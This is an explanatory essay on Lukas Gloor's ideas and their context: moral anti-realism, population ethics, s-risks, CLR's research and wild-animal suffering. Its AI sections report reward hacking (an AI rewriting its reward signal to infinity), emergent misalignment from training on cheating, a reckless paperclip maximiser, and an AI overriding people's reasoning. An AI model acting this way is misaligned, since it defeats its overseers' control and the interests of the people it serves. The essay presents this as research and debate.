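Many people have "doing good impartially" as a life goal, but Gloor considered this under-defined. He thought some interpretations, such as sorting pebbles, were clearly wrong, but several were defensible. One candidate is preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences. At least as a first step, it would require him to care as much about helping a narcissist become emperor of his own planet as about helping an activist reduce animal suffering. Satisfying the activist's preferences might not even make her better off, since she may care more about the animals than about herself. Gloor thought preference utilitarianism worked better as a guide to how people with different goals can get along than as a definition of altruism.

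People who don't yet know what they value can aim to follow whatever they would conclude after careful reflection. Gloor imagined them reflecting in a mansion by a lake in a forest, where an AI adviser could simulate copies of them to find out what they would believe if they had read the same philosophers in a different order. Even there, their conclusions might depend on who else was present or how persuasive the adviser was, and they might finish with several options and no clear favourite. They therefore have to judge when to stop reflecting, because they may not understand the alternatives if they commit too early and may never form convictions if they keep waiting for an answer.

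Gloor separated having a goal from imposing it. A Democrat can badly want to win without poisoning the tea of Republican voters. Similarly, someone can devote their life to a moral aim and still respect people who have other aims, because under anti-realism no one's moral goal applies to everybody. Anti-realism therefore removes one excuse for coercion, the claim to know the true morality. But it gives no reason for restraint to someone who doesn't care about cooperation, and Gloor accepted that some people with outrageous aims make no error of reasoning.

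### Moral uncertainty

Many effective altruists believe that moral truth exists but are unsure what it is. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, argued that they can't be confident it exists while they remain unsure what it is. For example, someone may be certain that torturing innocent children is wrong but not know whether it is good to create additional happy people. Their certainty about torture shows at most that some moral questions have answers, which doesn't mean that the question about creating people has one.

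A realist might compare this to seeing a big grey animal behind some bushes and being sure it is there without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino. Early chemists and mathematicians may have been in a similar position. Gloor replied that chemists and mathematicians agree on methods for settling disputes, while moral philosophers disagree about the methods too. He also doubted that the earliest thinkers had the modern subjects in mind. If a cave dweller thought about "counting and things related to it", Gloor argued, the thought was too vague to include or exclude imaginary numbers.

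This reply is weaker than it looks, because the alchemists also lacked agreed methods and would still have been right to bet that there was something to discover. Parfit wrote in 1984 that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, so high hopes for agreement were not irrational. Gloor remarked that those hopes had arguably not come true since, but four decades is not long for a young subject. He also mentioned some evidence that helps realists. Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, supported the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and the protection of animals. People who reason impartially do seem to converge on some things, but they have not converged on population ethics, which is the sort of question Gloor had in mind. His argument gives people who are unsure of the answers in population ethics a good reason to be less sure that there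 are any, while still allowing them to think realism may be true.

Whether moral realism is true affects whose opinions should count. If it is true, disagreement from a well-informed philosopher is a reason to reconsider, whereas if it is false, Gloor would give weight to well-informed people who share his most fundamental intuitions. That could become an excuse to ignore critics, which he tried to prevent by counting an intuition as fundamental only if a person would not give it up unless they had to.

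### Population ethics without a ranking

Gloor's *Population Ethics Without Axiology* (2022) applies the framework to the question of how to value possible lives. Philosophers usually begin by looking for an axiology, such as the view that good experiences are what is valuable. Gloor noticed an inconsistency among effective altruists. They usually assume that one side must be wrong when two people disagree about population ethics, but they hesitate to say this when one person longs to live forever and another doesn't. He suggested treating both disagreements as differences in life goals.

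Gloor distinguished minimal morality, the basic consideration everyone owes to other people's goals, from ambitious morality, which is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing they can. As long as the population and its goals are fixed, ambitious moralities overlap a good deal in practice and resemble preference utilitarianism. They diverge when a decision determines who will exist.

Suppose a government can found a distant colony of a million people. Some possible colonists would be grateful to have been created. Others would lead happy lives and still say that nothing would have been lost if they had never existed. The government can't decide whether to found the colony by asking the colonists, because the answer depends on which ones it creates. In Gloor's framework, there is no correct ranking of outcomes, so one person can make founding happy worlds a life goal and another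 can concentrate on preventing miserable ones without either being mistaken about the ranking.

A classical utilitarian will say that not creating a million happy people is a loss, whatever anyone's goals are. It may also seem that if possible people have no claim to be created, they have no claim against a miserable existence either. The natural answer is that creating a miserable person leaves someone who can complain, whereas not creating a happy person doesn't. Classical utilitarians don't accept that a loss requires someone to complain about it.

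One reader thought the details of Gloor's view went beyond what follows from giving up axiology. Gloor agreed, but said the distinction between minimal and ambitious morality was central to his framework. He also said "without an objective axiology" would have been a more accurate title, since individuals can still have their own rankings.

### Wei Dai and whose philosophy an AI should follow

The same disagreement comes up in AI safety, because an AI that acts on human values needs a way to work out what they are. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed combining each person's preferences according to that person's own views about how to combine them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, worried that if moral realism were true, only a small fraction of the universe's resources might end up being used in line with the true morality, because many people have poor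 ideas about how to develop their values.

Gloor replied that someone could write a post about the "infectiousness of realism". If a person gives realism even a small chance, and thinks their actions matter infinitely more if it is true, they will end up making decisions as if it were true. An AI could treat this as one more preference about preferences, though the results would be unpredictable if realism were false. Gloor guessed that Dai would prefer to teach AI systems how to do philosophy, and wondered how anyone would know they had found the right way. He thought that at some point people have to hand over to a method they have chosen in advance.

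Dai told Gloor he had some small hope that someone would find a method most philosophically sophisticated people would recognize as clearly right, as has happened in mathematics and science. Failing that, he wanted global coordination so that competition between AI developers wouldn't lock in anyone's values too soon. If realism was right, he thought "metaphilosophical paternalism" would be necessary, meaning that the AI should not simply defer to people whose ideas about how to reason are bad.

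Gloor had some sympathy for overriding people's bad ideas about their own goals. He described a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is to spend happy moments near her house, and asked whether this was what she truly wanted. He leaned heavily towards respecting people's goals, but had doubts when someone hadn't considered the alternatives and the goal made them unhappy. He and Dai disagreed about whether there is one right way to reason that could settle such cases. In a later comment, he suggested that Dai might be undecided between incompatible ways of reasoning and mistaking this for uncertainty about a question that has an answer. He added that most prominent alignment researchers in effective altruism reason as anti-realists do, so he would probably be satisfied with the philosophy of an AI trained on their judgments, provided they had solved alignment.

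### What this means for suffering

Gloor's anti-realism neither requires nor rules out giving suffering priority, but it changes what he can say to people who disagree. In his view, someone who has thought carefully, knows the facts and still cares more about creating happiness has a different life goal and is not making a mistake. The same goes for people who reject tranquilism, his theory of what makes experiences good or bad. People can still be wrong by their own standards. Someone who has never considered that digital minds could suffer, for example, may be overlooking something they would care about. If they have overlooked nothing of this kind, he can only appeal to shared intuitions or propose the kind of joint work he had already recommended.

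Some people who care about suffering will find this too weak. The realist who had questioned Gloor's high bar gave the example of someone being roasted alive inside a bronze bull, and said that such a state has moral force for every agent. Gloor can point out that almost no human is indifferent to agony, but he accepted that an alien mind could be indifferent without making an error.

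## Public writing since 2023: AI alignment, wild animals and forum debate

Gloor had probably left the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) by 2023, since he mentioned his "former colleagues" there in a forum post that year. An older version of CLR's *Team* page, which lists the 2023 summer fellows as past fellows, doesn't include him. The newer version, which lists the 2026 summer fellows, doesn't include him either, even among the trustees and advisers. The public record doesn't show when or why he left, or where he has worked since.

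### An appeal to alignment researchers

In the 2023 post, Gloor argued that people who work on AI alignment may be better placed to reduce s-risks than the people who had specialised in them, including himself. He and his colleagues had started from a kind of outcome that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values and then looked for ways it might come about, whereas most research starts from a known problem and looks for a fix. He admitted that their approach invites bias, because people who look for reasons to expect a disaster tend to find them. It had also attracted people with strong moral motivation, few of whom knew much about how developers build and train AI systems.

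Preventing s-risks also seems to require predicting a world that AI has already transformed, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead. Gloor responded by focusing on the goals of the first very powerful AI systems. An agent keeps pursuing its goals in circumstances nobody foresaw, so a researcher who can influence these systems' goals has less need to predict what they will face.

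He suggested that developers could train early systems to reason only about the short term and avoid building powerful AIs with "little to lose". A paperclip maximiser, for example, would regard a flourishing human civilisation and an empty universe as about equally bad, since neither contains paperclips, so it might bargain recklessly. He also suggested that developers could find out why malevolent traits evolved in some humans and keep similar incentives out of AI training.

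Gloor denied that ordinary alignment work already takes care of this. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still try to influence what a misaligned AI is like. Progress in alignment may also turn some complete failures into near misses, which he had long thought could involve more suffering. He was unsure whether more alignment work raises or lowers s-risks overall, and proposed combining it with targeted safeguards so that the two together lower them.

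Gloor also addressed readers who care more than he does about creating happy lives. He thought that people who want many children have a duty to take reasonable precautions so that none of the children ends up predictably miserable, and that people who want a large future have a similar duty.

Gloor's argument is stronger on how influence on the future might last than on how anyone would know that the influence was good. He acknowledged in a footnote that researchers must also be able to tell which features of an AI make s-risks more or less likely. He thought it might be too early for that, so for the time being he mainly asked alignment researchers to look for opportunities.

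He also explained why he and his colleagues had narrowed the definition of an s-risk. The old one could cover a utopia with occasional headaches, and some readers found it off-putting because it sounded as if CLR wanted to prevent such a future.

### Reward and good character

Gloor and Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, discussed how an AI acquires its goals. Their exchange appears in *All of Lukas_Gloor's Comments + Replies*, Gloor's page on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. The page gives no dates, but Byrnes mentions an alignment plan he published in 2023.

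Gloor picked out a dilemma from Byrnes's work, in which designers get an AI with unintended aims whether or not it learns to predict its rewards accurately. In Byrnes's model, one part of the AI issues rewards and another learns to predict how much reward each plan will bring. If the predictions become perfectly accurate, the AI will be drawn to a plan to hack the first part and set the rewards to infinity. If the predictions stay inaccurate, the AI is pursuing something other than what its rewards specify.

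Byrnes thought he and Gloor were "probably on basically the same page". He was somewhat pessimistic about trying to instill a particular goal by choosing rewards and a training environment. He noted that many adults try to take care of their children, but many don't. He saw two alternatives. Developers could look inside the system and work on its goals more directly, or they could treat AIs as people treat the next generation, trusting them to have "good hearts" without being able to predict their exact aims.

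In another comment, Gloor asked how some people develop real goodwill and high integrity without sharing all of other people's goals. If developers could reproduce this in an AI, the AI might be trustworthy without having a perfect copy of human values. He said he knew people who would probably fund research on how prosocial and antisocial motives evolved and how they might arise in AI training. One commenter advised applicants to read an essay on why evolution is a bad analogy for advanced AI. The warning is fair because developers, unlike natural selection, choose what to reward and can inspect the result.

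### Doubt and new leadership at CLR

The EA Foundation (legally Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus) has been in liquidation since 16 December 2024. No reason appears on its website. Its president is Althaus, Gloor's co-author on s-risks. CLR is now a separate charity registered in England and Wales, with its own trustees.

Jesse Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025. For six years he had thought that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world. Over the previous year or so he had become convinced that people are "clueless" about whether work meant to reduce s-risks raises or lowers expected suffering.

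Cluelessness in this sense is worse than ordinary uncertainty. Making AIs better at cooperating, for example, might prevent a ruinous conflict between them, or it might help AIs with cruel goals work together. Someone who could justify a 55% chance of a good effect would have some reason to go ahead, but a clueless person has no good grounds for choosing 55% over 45%, because too many of the possible effects are unknown or impossible to weigh against each other.

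The three other researchers on CLR's conceptual team came to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board did not. Clifton took a part-time job at the funder Polaris Ventures to lead its animal welfare grants, though he wasn't confident that animal work avoided the problem. One commenter replied that an action's effects over the first hundred years or so closely approximate its total effects. If so, much animal work would avoid the problem, but this would be little help to people whose whole aim is to influence the far future.

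Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over from Clifton. They accepted that s-risk work is hard to make robust, partly because the outcomes it aims to prevent are unlikely in absolute terms, but they thought CLR should continue. Taylor left that August. In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, Cook (2025) described two main lines of research and asked donors for $400,000 to expand in 2026.

One line of research concerns the personas, or characters, that language models take on. Training a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating to earn reward, sometimes makes it malicious in general. CLR contributed to the original paper on this effect, known as emergent misalignment, and led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. In this method, the training examples include an instruction to behave badly, so that the model is less likely to do so without one. Unpublished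 work examines whether training on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss makes models spiteful.

The other line of work concerns "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side at least as well off however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, two AIs on the verge of war might agree to simulate the war and accept the result, sparing both the destruction. CLR is drafting proposals on this for AI companies. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the researchers who had come to share Clifton's doubts, leads the work. Cook noted that attempts to promote such bargains might sometimes undermine them.

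The research on personas is close to what Gloor asked for in 2023, when he wrote that CLR had only recently begun working with language models. There is no public evidence that his post influenced the choice to pursue it.

### Does evolution dull unavoidable suffering?

Gloor's latest known full post, published on 3 February 2026, is about wild animals, a subject on which Tomasik had done much early work. It responds to a debate that began in 1995, when the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for what he called the Buddhist Premise, the claim that under reasonable conditions the average wild animal suffers more than it enjoys. Most species produce far more young than can survive, so a typical animal dies soon after birth, often horribly. Ng also offered a mathematical proof.

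In 2019, Ng and Zach Groff, now Freitas-Groff, published a correction showing that Ng's proof contained an error and that either suffering or enjoyment can predominate in his model. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, Freitas-Groff suspected that the original result had influenced more people than realised it, because writers often supported the claim that suffering predominates with several sources that all cited Ng. He stressed that suffering might still predominate and that both models were probably deeply flawed.

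The corrected mathematics led to a new argument, which Gloor named the "Evening Out Argument". It assumes that feeling pain uses up resources. In an invented example, making an injury hurt twice as much uses an extra 10 units of energy each time an animal is injured, and the extra caution is worth 2 units. If the chance of injury is 10%, the stronger pain uses 1 extra unit on average, which is less than the benefit. At 90% it uses 9, so natural selection should favour the milder pain. If this is right, the most common and least avoidable harms in nature hurt less than they appear to.

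Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, granted that this might be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little to gain from protecting their limbs. Sea turtles also lose most of their young, but the survivors may live for 50 to 80 years and benefit throughout from pain that teaches them to protect their limbs. Only survivors reproduce, so Gloor saw no reason why hatchlings should feel less pain when a bird eats them. Selection could in principle delay the onset of strong pain until after the dangerous early days, but that would require a further adaptation, and a hatchling already in a bird's beak gains nothing by saving energy.

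He also thought the argument overlooks much of what animals feel. Pain from an injury may teach a lesson, but hunger has to keep an animal looking for food however often it has been hungry before, because an animal that got used to hunger would stop foraging. Fear likewise has to keep prey animals watchful even when no predator is near, and prey far outnumber predators. Gloor expected such background states to be negative more often than positive, because a body can be too cold, thirsty, tired or threatened in many ways and just right in only a few. This reasoning shows that hunger must keep motivating the animal, but not how much it must hurt, since mild discomfort might be enough.

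Some suffering has no function. An animal can't groom away a parasite in its gut, and the parasite often does best if its host stays alive. Arthritis comes late in life, when most animals have already reproduced, so selection does little to prevent it. Gloor saw no equally common form of happiness without a function, since an animal in chronic pain can often still breed, whereas selection works against permanent bliss.

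He also argues that evolution can only modify what already exists, which is why the human back is better suited to a four-legged ancestor. Fear, physical pain and social pain may depend on partly separate systems, so reducing one can expose an animal to more of another. Even a well-tuned balance would hold only in the environment that produced it, and most changes to that environment would probably leave the animals worse off, at least until they adapt.

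Gloor concluded that people should either stay uncertain about whether wild animals' lives are good on balance or study the lives of representative animals. He suspected that experts who agreed on all the facts might still disagree, because no exchange rate between happiness and suffering is uniquely correct. This fits his moral anti-realism. Commenting on Freitas-Groff's post, Magnus Vinding had also distinguished the claim that there is more suffering than happiness from the claim that the suffering matters more, and cited Gloor's tranquilism as a defence of the second kind of view.

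Gloor thought it made little practical difference to most effective altruists whether nature contains more suffering than happiness. Even someone convinced that it does, he argued, has strong reasons not to campaign for destroying the rainforest, including the risk of irreversible mistakes. And people who think nature is good on balance can surely find better uses for space than filling it with wild ecosystems.

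Abraham Rowe, who co-founded the Wild Animal Initiative, commented that he hadn't really seen scientists in the field use such arguments, which came mostly from philosophy and economics papers. Gloor agreed and said he was writing for non-experts. Toby Tremlett, who chose the post to promote on the forum, found it persuasive against "a notion I didn't realise I held".

Jim Buhler challenged the preference for observation, arguing that an evolutionary reason to expect suffering may be stronger evidence than an impression formed by watching some animals. He thought there was such a reason, since punishment often motivates behaviour better than reward does. Gloor answered, as devil's advocate, that an animal learns to avoid punishment but keeps seeking out reward, so it may end up with more reward. Buhler replied that many painful situations are hard to avoid, and that if theory and observation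 are both weak, perhaps no available evidence justifies a confident view. Another commenter, Nick Laing, wanted someone to put a small camera and a fitness tracker on a deer, and guessed that its life would look better than people expect.

Buhler's doubt is hard to dismiss. A camera can show a deer fleeing or resting, but not how much a minute of fear counts against an hour of rest. Several of Gloor's points are also abstract evolutionary reasoning, as he admitted in the comments. They are good reasons to distrust the Evening Out Argument, but much weaker evidence that suffering predominates.

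### Fanaticism and Covid

After that discussion, Gloor commented under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a post by Althaus and others. They say fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and describe it as a mix of absolute certainty, extreme tribalism and readiness to use any means. A reader had recommended a list of thinkers on the subject, and Gloor objected that about half were Marxists, given what Marxist regimes had done. He agreed that movements acting in the name of reason or liberty can become fanatical too, and compared anti-communist purges to witch hunts. The reader pointed to the killings in Indonesia and the Western-backed dictatorship that followed, and argued that understanding an ideology means reading its theorists. Gloor preferred to learn about such events from good historians, but his case against reading Marxist literature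 is weakened by his admission that he hadn't read much of it.

Gloor had already accepted that perhaps no argument would persuade people who don't care about cooperation. In another recent comment, he hoped everyone else would band together to keep such people from gaining too much influence.

By early February 2026 he had also defended effective altruists' early response to Covid. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, had said in April 2020 that the British government's scientific advisers were weeks ahead of the movement's discussions. Lewis compared amateurs who had correctly opposed the government's policy to a broken clock. Gloor, one of those amateurs, recalled loudly saying that the government was wrong, a day or two before it changed course in March 2020. He argued that ministers had asked their advisers only about policies they already considered feasible,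 and that anyone who followed the data obsessively could make decent estimates of the death rate with simple arithmetic. He also pointed out that in autumn 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, listened to scientists who wrongly believed the population had reached herd immunity. Johnson's choice of advisers is a good reason not to trust every expert, but it doesn't show that the amateurs had reasoned well in March.

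Gloor said his forecasts from that time had held up remarkably well and referred readers to his comments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. He also admitted he had been wrong to think it fairly likely, on hardly any evidence, that government experts were misreading data from a cruise ship outbreak.

In an older exchange on his Alignment Forum page, Gloor argued that someone with a strong record, such as Yudkowsky, should trust his own intuitions and assume he isn't a crackpot. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed, but said this doesn't help outside observers decide what to believe when they can't check those intuitions. Gloor's Covid forecasts are easier to judge because he made many of them in public.
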